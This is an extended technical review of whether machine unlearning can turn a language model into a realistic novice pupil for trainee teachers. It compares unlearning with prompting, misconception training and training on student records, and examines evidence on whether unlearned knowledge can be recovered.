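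The researchers looked more closely at coaching on exception handling. The 10% pupil began to improve within the first few rounds and kept improving. The 30% and 50% pupils had long stretches of low scores with occasional right answers, and improved late. So how quickly a pupil progressed under the same coach varied with the pupil. Song and colleagues hope to grade human students by their pupils' progress, but that would require giving every student a pupil in the same state. It would also require knowing that good teaching produces more progress than bad teaching, which the experiment couldn't show because it had no bad coach for comparison.

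### A conversation about exceptions

The paper gives one example of a pupil before and after coaching, from the 10% level. The question is about the purpose of this line in a Python program:

```
raise NewError('msg') from original_error
```

Python raises an exception when something goes wrong, such as a missing file. A program can catch the exception and raise another that makes more sense to its users. In what programmers call exception chaining, the word `from` links the new exception to the original, so the error report shows both.

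Before coaching, the pupil chose the option saying that `from` hides the original error to make the system more secure. It explained that hiding error messages keeps attackers from reading sensitive information. After coaching, it chose the right option and explained that `from` links the new error to the original and shows the underlying cause, which helps with debugging. Song and colleagues call this "genuine conceptual change".

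The first answer is a believable mistake because it would be right about a similar line, `raise NewError('msg') from None`, which does hide the original error. A pupil who had confused the two lines could give a student teacher a lot of useful practice.

It is less clear whether unlearning caused the mistake. At the 10% level, the pupil got about 25% of the test questions wrong, but the base model already got about 15% wrong. If the pupil still missed every question that the base model missed, about three fifths of its errors were there before the unlearning. The paper doesn't give the base model's answer to the exception question, which would show whether this mistake was one of them.

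The evidence for conceptual change is also weak. Each explanation mostly elaborates the option the pupil had chosen. The second mentions the link, the higher-level error, the underlying cause and debugging, in the same order as the right option. A pupil that had learned only which option was right could have written it by paraphrasing that option. It would be a better test to ask the pupil what `from None` does, or to have it predict the error report of a new program, because neither task supplies the explanation.

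### The missing comparison with prompting

According to the abstract, unlearned pupils gave "more novice-like responses than prompt-only baselines", and the conclusion describes their knowledge states as more stable than those from prompting. But the results don't include a prompted pupil. They compare the unlearned model only with the base model answering as well as it could. The second version of the paper, dated 30 March 2026, still lists a comparison with prompting as future work.

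The outcome of such a comparison is not obvious. Unlearning cut the Python model's accuracy by just over 40%, while Apartsin and colleagues' best prompts cut Claude's accuracy by more than 80% in areas of mathematics it was supposed to have forgotten.

Claude also kept its accuracy in the retained areas close to normal. When it played a fourth-grader who had forgotten fractions and base-ten arithmetic, it still answered 85% of the measurement questions and 79% of the algebra questions correctly. The prompt lowered scores in the areas chosen for forgetting further than unlearning did.

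A fall in accuracy is no reason to choose unlearning over prompting, because prompting can produce one too. But this doesn't make the prompted Claude a better novice, since Claude is far more capable than Mistral's model, the subject was different, and Claude's below-chance scores looked like pretence.

Other results favour unlearning. An and colleagues tested simulated students on 379 algebra questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, and found that models instructed to show low mastery tended to perform at their own level anyway. Liu and colleagues included a prompted model in their study of making models forget particular people. Its instructions kept it from revealing facts about those people in ordinary conversation, but it also refused to answer unrelated questions. It did poorly when the researchers tried to trick it, for instance with up to 100 examples of a model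 answering questions about other people. The unlearned model did better both on unrelated questions and against the tricks. Liu and colleagues' results support Song and colleagues' view of prompting better than Song and colleagues' own results do, though they concern secrecy about obscure people rather than the behaviour of a beginner.

A direct test would be easy to run. The researchers could instruct the original Mistral model to act as a pupil who doesn't know the 16 concepts, then give it the same 730 questions and a conversation with the same coach. They would have to try several prompts, because some work far better than others.

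### Stability and the pupil's own words

The research questions include whether unlearning produces a "stable" novice. The evidence for stability is that the results were consistent over five seeds, which shows that a developer who repeats the training will get a pupil with a similar overall score. That is useful if thirty students each need a comparable pupil.

The researchers didn't measure whether the pupil's knowledge stays the same during a conversation or when someone rewords a question. The coaching sessions can't test this, because the pupil's weights changed during them.

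It is also hard to judge whether the pupil sounds like a beginner, because the coach's model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rewrote what the pupil said. DeepSeek was supposed to change only grammar and tone, but it is good at Python and may have turned a muddled explanation into a clear one, removing some of what makes a beginner sound like a beginner. A reader who found the rewritten replies convincing would be judging both models together, and a developer might get the same effect by having DeepSeek play the pupil alone. The paper labels the explanations in the exception example as original, which probably means they are in the pupil's own wording. But it reports no test in which people rated how closely the pupil's replies, rewritten or not, resembled a beginner's.

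Two more claims in the abstract have little evidence behind them. According to the abstract, analysis of the conversations reveals "teaching moves that predict learning recovery". Showing this would require sorting the coach's messages into types, such as corrections, hints and worked examples, and checking whether some types preceded larger gains. The paper contains no such counts. According to the abstract, the paper also covers how the pupil's questions change over time, but it gives no figures for them. Those figures would have been valuable because Shahriar and Matsuda found that a pupil's follow-up questions led students to explain more. In the coaching procedure, the pupil mainly answers and the coach explains, so it is unclear how often this pupil would ask anything.

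### The case for the experiment

Despite these gaps, Song and colleagues made a model do worse on unseen questions about chosen topics, controlled roughly how much worse, and then improved it again through a process that resembles teaching. Someone who wants a range of weaker simulated pupils for trainee teachers to practise on could start from this work. Other researchers have also shown that models prompted to act as pupils often reveal too much, which supports the argument for changing the model itself.

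The researchers acknowledge that the experiment covered only one subject, one question format and one base model, and that unlearning does not reproduce the feelings and social pressures that affect how people learn. They plan to try mathematics, open-ended questions and other models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and they consider studies with human students a necessary next step.

Their plans don't include teaching a model that never learned Python alongside the unlearned one, although they would need that comparison to assess the teacher by its pupil's progress, as they hope to do. Training a new language model without any Python would be expensive, but researchers could avoid that expense by using an invented programming language. They could teach the language to one copy of a model, make that copy unlearn it, and then give the same lessons to it and to a copy that had never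 seen the language. If the unlearned copy improved faster, the difference would be an estimate of how much of its progress came from knowledge it already had.

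## Whether an unlearned model resembles a novice

The third premise is that a model that lacks particular knowledge behaves like a novice. Researchers who study unlearning compare their models with a model never trained on the material, and rarely with novices. A teacher would compare the model with real students, who make systematic errors, half-know many things and are sometimes most confident when they are wrong. A model can closely resemble either one without resembling the other.

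### Closeness to a never-trained model

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure closeness by giving both models the same test and comparing their predictions:

d = (1/m) Σ ‖Pred(θᵤ, xᵢ) − Pred(θᵣ, xᵢ)‖²

Here m is the number of test questions, xᵢ is one of them, θᵤ is the unlearned model and θᵣ is a model retrained without the forget set. For a four-option question, this means subtracting one model's probability for each option from the other's, squaring the four differences and adding them up. Unlearning succeeds if the average of these sums over all questions is below some small limit.

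Take the earlier question about `and`, and suppose that a never-trained model would guess, giving each option a probability of 0.25. The other pupils from that example then have these distances from it:

| Pupil | Probability of the right answer | Distance from the guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Target built from three wrong answers | 0 | 0.08 |
| Pupil who believes both sides always run | 0.02 | 0.63 |

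The pupil with the misconception is further from the guesser than the expert is. A developer who chose pupils by this measure would reject the pupil with the misconception, whom a student teacher could learn most from correcting.

*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) adds up the gaps between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on forgotten, retained and new material, so it penalizes a method for forgetting too much as well as too little. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) also compares activations, because two models can give similar answers and still differ internally. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares the unlearned model with a range of retrained models, since chance affects every training run.

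*Validity-Gated Evaluation* warns that a model trained without the material to be forgotten is an imperfect standard for comparison. Its remaining training data may contain related information, and a different training recipe would produce a different model.

The effect of unlearning also depends on the order in which a model learned its training data. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then had each model unlearn the same dataset. The models soon diverged, and the damage to their accuracy on school mathematics varied by over 20% depending on the order. Models that had learned the dataset last were generally the slowest to lose it. An unlearning method that uses only the forget set can't make all these models match the same model that never trained on that set. Song and colleagues' method also uses a retain set, so this result doesn't cover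 it, but they didn't measure how close their Python novice came to a model never trained on Python.

### What RESTOR found

Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, avoided having to retrain a large model by adding the material to be unlearned themselves. They started with Llama 3 8B, which got 65.8% of 1,051 facts about 50 famous people right. They trained it on 3,000 passages of false facts about the same people, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela, and then tried to make it unlearn those passages. The original model had not been trained on the passages, so successful unlearning should produce a model like it.

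They compared gradient ascent, NPO and a method that pushes the model's predictions away from those it made after the false passages. The false facts did the most harm when the passages also contained many true facts about unrelated subjects:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 65.8% |
| After the false passages | 44.5% |
| After gradient ascent | 38.0% |
| After pushing predictions away | 44.7% |
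| After NPO | 63.9% |

NPO brought the model almost back to its original state, while gradient ascent moved it further away. A slightly milder version of the experiment shows why. On questions that the model had answered correctly until the false passages changed its answers, gradient ascent removed the false answer 88% of the time but restored the right one only 21% of the time. In the other cases where the false answer was gone, the model gave a new wrong answer. NPO restored the right answer 73% of the time. The two methods would have scored about equally on a test that checked only whether the false answers were gone.

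So unlearning can bring a model close to the state it would have been in if it had never learned the facts, at least in favourable conditions. The conditions were favourable here because the researchers had only recently added the false facts, using LoRA, and then applied unlearning to the same small set of weights. A model's knowledge of Python comes from its original training and is not confined to a small set of weights in this way.

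The method also failed on a messier kind of corruption. The researchers took Wikipedia passages and replaced common names, such as John, with the names of five of the famous people. Training on these passages cut the model's accuracy on those five from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no unlearning method raised it above 32.4%.

The first stage of *RESTOR*, training on false answers until accuracy falls, resembles what Song and colleagues call unlearning when they make their Python novice. In *RESTOR*, NPO then brought the right answers back without using any document that contained them, so most of that knowledge must have survived the false passages. Song and colleagues used three wrong answers per question rather than one repeated falsehood, so their model may have lost more, but a fall in accuracy of this size doesn't show that it did.

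### How a beginner differs from a never-trained model

Even an unlearned model that exactly matched one never trained on the subject could imitate a novice poorly, because novices' misconceptions often come from partial learning, which such a model would lack. In algebra, students commonly expand 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4, multiplying only the first term. Someone who had never had a lesson on brackets would have no reason to make that mistake. A student who thinks that Python always evaluates both sides of `and` has probably learned that Python works through a line piece by piece, and has applied that idea too widely.

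An unlearned model may also have too much related knowledge to resemble a novice. Even if its training data had never covered short-circuit evaluation in Python, it would still have covered JavaScript and C, where the operator `&&` works the same way. The model could easily apply that rule to Python and answer correctly. Most Python beginners don't know several other programming languages, so to imitate a beginner, a developer would have to remove the model's knowledge of short-circuit evaluation in every language.

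Ignorance and misconception also differ in confidence, and teachers respond to how confident a pupil seems. In *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026), practising and trainee teachers judged simulated pupils made by several methods, none of which was unlearning. Three found the pupils' uncertainty inconsistent, particularly when a pupil already knew the answer. Three also said they turned to direct instruction when a pupil seemed very unsure. Teachers may therefore teach a simulated pupil with unrealistic confidence differently from a real one.

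Much of the research on unlearning concerns facts, and Apartsin and colleagues point out that skills are harder to delimit. A model either states that Paris is the capital of France or it doesn't, but skill with fractions covers a family of problems. A student who is weak at fractions still solves some of them, depending on the problem's structure and the student's misconceptions. Leaving a model with part of a skill therefore requires choosing which problems it can still solve, because a random selection of correct answers would not resemble partial mastery.

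Skills also depend on one another, and children who do well in one area of mathematics tend to do well in others. But Apartsin and colleagues found that their simulated pupils' scores in different areas had weak, slightly negative correlations, from about −0.10 to −0.24. They take this as a good sign, because it suggests that suppressing one skill does little harm to the rest. That is useful for controlling what a simulated pupil knows, but it makes a class of them less like a real one.

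### A pupil who knows list comprehensions but not loops

Beginners in Python soon meet loops like this one:

```
squares = []
for n in [1, 2, 3]:
    squares.append(n * n)
```

The program takes each number in turn and adds its square to the list, which ends up as [1, 4, 9]. A list comprehension does the same thing in one line:

```
squares = [n * n for n in [1, 2, 3]]
```

Courses usually teach comprehensions after loops, as a shorthand for them. A student might copy a comprehension without understanding it, but a student who can explain it and adapt it to a new problem already understands repetition, which is the hard part of a loop.

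Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn loops. The forget set has questions about `for` and `while` statements, and the retain set has questions about other topics, including list comprehensions. Training then suppresses correct answers about loops while protecting those about comprehensions. Song and colleagues' rule of removing the most common concepts could produce this result.

A student teacher asks the pupil for a list of squares, expecting it to get stuck, but it writes a list comprehension. When she asks what the line does, it explains that Python takes each number from the list and squares it, which also explains what the loop does. She has little left to teach except the syntax of a `for` statement, and she may well conclude that the pupil was pretending.

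Unlearning loops could also damage the model's knowledge of comprehensions, which would make it more like a real beginner. But a developer who measured accuracy on the retain set would count this as a failure, because the model was supposed to keep comprehensions.

Comparison with a never-trained model doesn't settle which result is right, because "never trained on loops" could describe two models that would make very different pupils. Loops appear in a large share of Python programs, so if a developer removed only the lessons about loops, a new model would still learn loops from the programs. If the developer removed every program containing a loop, the model would learn very little Python.

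Requiring a pupil to know the prerequisites of everything it knows would exclude the impossible pupils. Suppose five components form a chain, each requiring the one before it: variables, lists, loops, list comprehensions and nested list comprehensions. If a pupil either knows or doesn't know each one, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles, but only six obey the rule. They run from knowing nothing to knowing all five, adding one component at a time. Real subjects branch, so they allow more profiles than a chain does, but the rule still excludes many.

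Developers could apply this rule before unlearning by adding everything that depends on loops to the forget set. They would first have to map the prerequisites, and a larger forget set is more likely to damage the model's other abilities. Even then, the pupil would have plausible gaps but would still need to make a beginner's mistakes.

### Teaching a model a misconception

A developer can also teach a model misconceptions instead of removing its correct knowledge. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with linear equations in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*. Their software generates 16 types of equation and solves each step by step, either correctly or with one of 20 misconceptions, most taken from earlier studies of students' errors.

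One of these misconceptions is multiplying only the constant inside a bracket, not the x term. Given 2(3x + 4) = 20, a student with this misconception writes 3x + 8 = 20 and finds that x = 4, instead of writing 6x + 8 = 20 and finding that x = 2.

The researchers used three models with four to eight billion weights and trained each to solve at least 90% of the equations correctly. They then taught each model a single misconception. To succeed, a model had to reproduce the misconception on at least 90% of the problems where it applied and solve at least 90% of the other problems correctly.

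Models trained only on the misconception learned it, but their accuracy usually also fell on equations where it didn't apply. Mixing in correct solutions largely solved this problem, even at a ratio of one correct example to every four with the misconception. In the bracket example, the model still reproduced the error more than 90% of the time.

The models also needed worked solutions to learn the misconceptions. When the researchers trained them on wrong final answers alone, the models reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, regardless of the number of examples. Liu, Chen and colleagues explain that a final answer doesn't show where the error enters the solution. For example, an answer of x = 4 could come from several different mistakes.

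This is another reason not to expect misconceptions from the Python novice, whose training contained no working. The comparison isn't exact, since it may be easier to pick a wrong option from a list than to calculate a wrong number without writing out the steps. But Song and colleagues took their wrong answers from plausible alternatives, not from records of what students chose, so nothing in the training favoured the mistakes students make. They describe the novice's errors as "genuine conceptual disruption rather than random noise", but to support that, they would have to show that the errors follow a pattern across questions.

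The algebra experiment used only problems and solutions generated by software, and the researchers didn't compare the finished models with individual students. They also didn't try to teach the models out of their misconceptions.

In a second experiment, the researchers taught each model ten misconceptions at once, to imitate a tutor who knows the errors students make. With enough examples, the models learned to reproduce the misconceptions, while their accuracy at solving equations correctly rose from 93% to 98%. A model can therefore learn to produce misconceptions reliably without losing the correct method.

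### Predicting what a student will do

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HACHIMI-II*, like Wu and colleagues, ask the model to predict what a particular student will do instead of playing the student. Their method has four steps and involves no training:

1. The model describes the student in the third person, using the student's past answers and a matching profile from a collection of a million invented students.
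2. For each new question, it predicts which of the necessary ideas the student can use, what error the student will make, if any, and how confident the student will be.
3. Fixed rules turn this prediction into limits on the answer, such as one sentence of explanation or an error at a certain step.
4. The model writes the answer, and the system has it try again if the answer breaks a limit.

In one question, a student walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15, so the average speed is 12. The system had to predict the answer of a real student who had answered 80% of earlier questions correctly but only 43% of word problems. It predicted that the real student would average the two speeds, and it answered 12.5. The real student did get the question wrong, but the data doesn't show what the answer was. All three role-play methods in the comparison answered 12.

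Jiang and colleagues measured how closely a group of simulated students resembled the real group with the Wasserstein-1 distance:

W₁ = (1/S) Σ |acc₍ₖ₎ − âcc₍ₖ₎|

S is the number of students. The formula ranks the real students by accuracy, does the same for the simulated ones, and averages the accuracy gap between real and simulated students of the same rank. A distance of 0.05 means these gaps average five percentage points.

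| Questions | HACHIMI-II | Best role-play method |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese third-grade mathematics | 0.039 | 0.327 |
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 0.046 | 0.119 |
| Brazilian secondary-school science exam | 0.169 | 0.409 |

HACHIMI-II's simulated groups were between 2.4 and 8.4 times closer to the real ones than those from the best role-play method. On the Brazilian exam, the weakest third of real students answered 22% of questions correctly and the strongest third 61%. The corresponding HACHIMI-II groups scored 15% and 68%, while with the role-play methods both groups scored around 80%. Removing the prediction step raised the average simulated score on this exam from 38% to 80%, compared with a real average of 39%.

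The method was much worse at predicting which questions a student would miss, so it has learned more about how good each student is than about what each student knows. On the Chinese questions, it matched the real student's success or failure 75% of the time, compared with at most 53% for role-play. But those students answered 83% of the questions correctly, so a simulator that answered every question correctly would have matched them 83% of the time. On the other two sets, HACHIMI-II beat the best constant guess by only two or three percentage points.

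HACHIMI-II did better at producing errors in conversation. The researchers had it write the student's next message in real tutoring dialogues. When the real student had made a mistake, the role-play methods wrote a message without one 82% to 93% of the time. HACHIMI-II reproduced 31.5% of the real errors in one collection of dialogues and 56.5% in another, compared with 17.2% and 11.0% for the best role-play methods. An error counted as reproduced if another language model assigned it the same type of knowledge, step and cause as the real one. In the second collection, only about a quarter of the simulated errors matched a real one, so the higher rate came partly from making many more mistakes.

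Each prediction started from the real conversation up to that point, so the experiment doesn't show whether the simulated student would stay consistent over a conversation of its own, or how teaching would change it.

### Training on student records

*StudentSim* changes a model's weights, as unlearning does, but trains the model to match real students' behaviour. One student rarely leaves enough records to train a model, so the researchers first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the pooled records of 100 or 200 people. They then made a separate copy for each of 60 other people and trained it on that person's records, which ranged from about 70 for a learner of English to 1,000 for a chess player.

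The researchers scored each simulator on two things. Fidelity is how well its responses to new problems match the person's own, such as the move a chess player made. Responsiveness is how often it moves from the person's wrong response to the right one after a tutor's guidance. They compared it with GPT-5.4, which received a description of the person in its prompt:

| | Chess | English writing | Mathematics |
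|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, *StudentSim* | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Responsiveness, *StudentSim* | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Fidelity improves a lot in chess, which had by far the most records, and only a little in mathematics, where the test covered just 15 students with 66 questions each. Maia2, a chess program that predicts the moves of players at a given level, came fairly close in fidelity, at 0.45, but it can't read a tutor's advice, and its responsiveness was 0.27.

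The responsiveness score measures whether the simulator reached the right answer, not whether the real student did. A simulated pupil that obeyed every hint would get full marks, however slowly the real student learned. The test also didn't include the kind of misleading or empty feedback that Do and colleagues used to identify simulated pupils that accept any correction. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, warn that a simulated student can sound realistic and still react unrealistically to teaching, which a score of 0.92 in mathematics doesn't rule out.

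The researchers also used the simulator to train a chess tutor, rewarding advice that led the simulated player to a better move. Experienced players found no misleading errors in 90.5% of this tutor's responses, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. But only the first tutor's reward included a penalty for misdescribing the board, and that could account for much of the difference.

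### What a fair comparison would measure

None of these studies compared prompting, unlearning and training on student data. The studies of HACHIMI-II and *StudentSim* didn't include an unlearned model.

The closest is a comparison of two of the three. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, used about 1,900 real conversations between mathematics tutors and middle-school students. They fine-tuned small Llama models on some of the students' messages and prompted larger OpenAI models to play the student in four ways. Each model then wrote the student's next message in conversations held back from training:

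| Match with the real student | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of message, such as an answer | 66–68% | 50–58% |
| Right or wrong when the student was | 56–58% | 59–60% |
| Same error, when the student made one | 5–8% | 1–3% |

Fine-tuning made the simulated pupils behave and write more like students, but it didn't make them better at matching when a student would be right or wrong. Both approaches nearly always failed to reproduce the student's actual error. HACHIMI-II's 31.5% comes from the same collection of dialogues, but it counts any error of the same broad type as a match. By that looser standard, even plain role-play reproduced 15.7%.

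A three-way test should start from one open model and one set of real students. Each method would receive the same records of a student's past work. The prompt would describe what the student knows and gets wrong, unlearning would target the components the student had failed, and training would use the student's answers and working. On questions held back from all three, the researchers could then compare each pupil with its student on:

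- accuracy for each knowledge component, including whether the pupil knows anything without its prerequisites
- which wrong answers it gives, and how confident it is in them
- how often it changes its answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback.

The last comparison needs the real students' reactions to the same feedback, which are harder to collect than test scores. The students should also take a second, equivalent test, because people don't answer consistently, and a simulator can't be expected to match a student better than the student's two tests match each other. The comparison should also include a constant guess, for the reason seen with the Chinese mathematics questions.

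Every method, not just unlearning, also needs a test of what it damages. *Sherpa* (2026), a paper on training AI teachers, notes that training on student behaviour can weaken a model's knowledge and reasoning.

A developer could also combine the methods by unlearning the correct rule and then training the model on a student's misconception, with the working included. If this model resembled the student no more closely than one trained on the misconception alone, any benefit of unlearning would have to be in how the model responds to being taught.

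## What fine-tuning brings back

Fine-tuning restored some of the score that Song and colleagues' Python novice had lost. This gain could reflect new learning or restored access to hidden knowledge. Telling the two apart tests the second premise of the argument for unlearning (that it removes knowledge) and the fifth (that a pupil's progress measures the teaching).

### Savings

Psychologists have long had a way to detect memories that a person can't recall. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and memorised them again. Relearning usually took less work. He called the difference savings, which as a fraction of the original effort is

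S = (n₁ − n₂) / n₁

where n₁ is the number of readings a list needs at first and n₂ the number it needs later. A list that takes 20 readings at first and 8 a month later gives savings of 60%. Savings of zero would mean that the old list is as hard to learn as a new one.

Animals show savings too. An animal that has learned to blink at a tone because a puff of air always follows it will stop blinking if the tone keeps coming without the puff. As *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) explains, such responses return faster the second time, so the original memory can't have gone entirely. *Lost but not erased* (2026) tested for the same effect in speech models that had switched from one language to another. Because of their earlier exposure, the models needed fewer training steps to reach a set accuracy in the lost language.

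Nobody can count the steps a language model first needed to learn Python, because it learned Python in the same training as everything else. The best substitute for n₁ is the number of steps a never-trained model would need, but researchers don't always use it. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that some studies compare a learner with its earlier self, some with a learner trained on different material, and some with one that never saw the material, so their savings figures may not be comparable.

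### Items that return without practice

When someone studies an old list again, both memory and new learning contribute to the result. Recovering items they didn't study again is stronger evidence of memory. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut reported this kind of recovery in a neural network in 1987. They trained the network on a set of associations, then disrupted these by training it on new ones. Retraining it on only some of the original associations improved its performance on the others as well.

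Their network had an extra set of fast-changing weights, but two ordinary weights can show the principle. Suppose a tiny network outputs 2w₁ + w₂ for question A, where the right answer is 5, and w₁ + 2w₂ for question B, where the right answer is 1. Training on A changes w₁ twice as much as w₂, because w₁ is multiplied by 2 in A's answer.

| | w₁, w₂ | Answer to A (right: 5) | Answer to B (right: 1) |
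|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 3, −1 | 5 | 1 |
| After disruption | 2, −2 | 2 | −2 |
| After retraining on A alone | 3.2, −1.4 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Never-trained network, after training on A alone | 2, 1 | 5 | 4 |

Retraining the disrupted network on A moves its answer to B most of the way back to the right one. The same training moves a never-trained network, whose weights start at zero, further from the right answer to B, so the recovery can't come from A's answer. The disrupted weights still contained information about B.

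The disruption had lowered both answers by 3, so retraining on A to reverse it also largely reversed it for B. If the disruption had changed only B's answer, retraining on A would have had no effect.

### A test for hidden facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this kind of recovery to test unlearning. They first defined removal, using questions such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the model's weights before unlearning and U(θ) its weights afterwards. Unlearning has removed the answer if

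I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In words, if the organisation had begun in the other year, and the training text had reflected this, the weights after unlearning would be no different except by chance.

If both years are equally likely beforehand, a model that always gives the right one reveals one bit of information, and so does a model that always gives the wrong one. By this definition, training a model to avoid right answers doesn't count as removal. If a model answers at random, its answers reveal nothing, but its weights may still contain the fact.

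Measuring mutual information directly would require many models, trained on texts in which the answer differed. Deeb and Roger's practical test works as follows:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help with the year Pac-Man came out.
2. Divide the facts at random into two sets, T and V, and make the model unlearn both.
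3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the right answers to T.
4. Test it on V.

Step 3 teaches the model nothing about V. If it now answers V correctly, the answers must still have been in its weights.

One of their datasets had questions about the years of twentieth-century events, with 628 in T and 157 in V. The researchers used ordinary sentences to make Llama 3 8B unlearn the facts, but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test it, so the test didn't depend on a single format. They tried six learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and used whichever recovered the most.

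They summarised the result as a recovery rate:

R = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format could help it too. If the unlearned model then scores 0.62 and the original 0.70, the recovery rate is 0.62/0.70, or 89%.

That figure overstates the recovery, because a model that guesses among four options scores 0.25, which already gives a recovery rate of 36%. Subtracting the guessing score from both accuracies gives a fairer figure, (0.62 − 0.25)/(0.70 − 0.25), or 82%.

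Guessing can also do better than one in four. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scored 46% on one widely used test. With a floor of 46%, the same two accuracies would mean a recovery of only 67%. The best floor is the score of a never-trained model after the same retraining, because that score reflects any such shortcuts.

### How much came back

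Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. For the last method, they trained the model on sentences that each stated a wrong option as fact, such as one giving the wrong year for Juan Carlos's accession. Song and colleagues also used wrong answers, three per Python question, but trained the model towards a mixture of them.

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method. This held for the years of events and for two other sets of questions, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when the researchers applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining brought back much of the model's knowledge of the years of events.

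The result was different for facts the researchers had added themselves. They fine-tuned the model on invented people's birth years, then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high with RMU, but below 35% with the gradient difference and wrong-answer methods. A model that had never seen any of the birth years scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T. So if the original model knew nearly all of V, those two methods came close to removing the facts.

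Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively shallow changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, tests such as TOFU, in which a model also learns about invented authors by fine-tuning, would make unlearning methods look more effective than they are. Knowledge of Python comes from original training, so the figure above 88% is more relevant to Song and colleagues' novice.

The birth-year result also shows how sensitive the test is to its data. An earlier version of the dataset accidentally listed some names more than once, with different years, and with that version the researchers could recover the unlearned information. After a reviewer's question led them to find and replace the duplicates, most of the recovery with gradient difference and wrong answers disappeared.

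Retraining might not recover facts that a model has been trained to hide one by one. To check this, Deeb and Roger taught a model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of those years, so the facts stayed in the first half. The model had to keep answering questions about other people's birth years, so it couldn't suppress the whole subject. Accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

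The test is better at proving that knowledge remains than that it has gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the rest. A model may also recover little because unlearning has broken it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured how much unlearning had changed models on the forgotten topic and on general material. Models that had changed a lot on the topic but little elsewhere regained a lot of accuracy, 27 percentage points for RMU and 30 for Adaptive RMU. Models with large general changes regained little because they no longer worked properly.

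The test needs independent facts, which is a more serious limitation for simulated pupils. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that independent sets would be hard to find for a skill such as programming, since someone who learns to read one loop can read others. Song and colleagues retrained and tested their novice on the same 16 concepts, so their results can't serve as such a test.

### Unrelated text

If fine-tuning on a lesson brings back knowledge that the lesson doesn't contain, almost any text might do the same. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested this with BLUR, a set of tests for unlearning methods. They made models forget Harry Potter, then fine-tuned the models on a passage about the character that didn't answer the test questions, on text about wizards and magic, or on *Lorem ipsum*, a meaningless filler text. For models made to forget 200 famous people, they used text about films and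 celebrities, text about car brands, or the same filler.

They compared each model's answers with those it had given before unlearning. Their score, ROUGE-L recall, is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both answers, divided by the length of the original answer:

| | Before fine-tuning | Related text | Less related text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
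| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Famous people, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Famous people, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Hu and colleagues concluded that all the texts helped and that more closely related ones helped more. The table only partly supports this, because filler lowered the scores for famous people, and text about car brands did about as well as text about celebrities.

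The score is also a poor measure of knowledge. Singh and colleagues point out that if the original answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the wrong answer "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83, while the correct answer "Paris is the capital of France" scores only 0.5.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found another problem: Hu and colleagues compared models after one pass through each BLUR text, so longer texts gave more training. Yoon and colleagues used the same number of training steps for every text and recorded the best score reached during training. Related text then lost most of its advantage, and filler restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as the other texts did.

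The researchers thought that the form of the sentences mattered more than their topic, and tested this on TOFU's invented authors. They made a model unlearn everything about ten authors, then fine-tuned it either on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. They then tested whether it could again give the full names of the ten forgotten authors.

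To measure how similar two sentences are in form, they used

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other and |s| is a sentence's length. "Cat" and "cart" differ by one added letter, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Questions about different authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for other questions about the same authors.

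Fine-tuning on the questions with a similar form restored more of the names for all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on further questions about the same authors restored nothing, but questions about other authors' names soon restored forgotten names.

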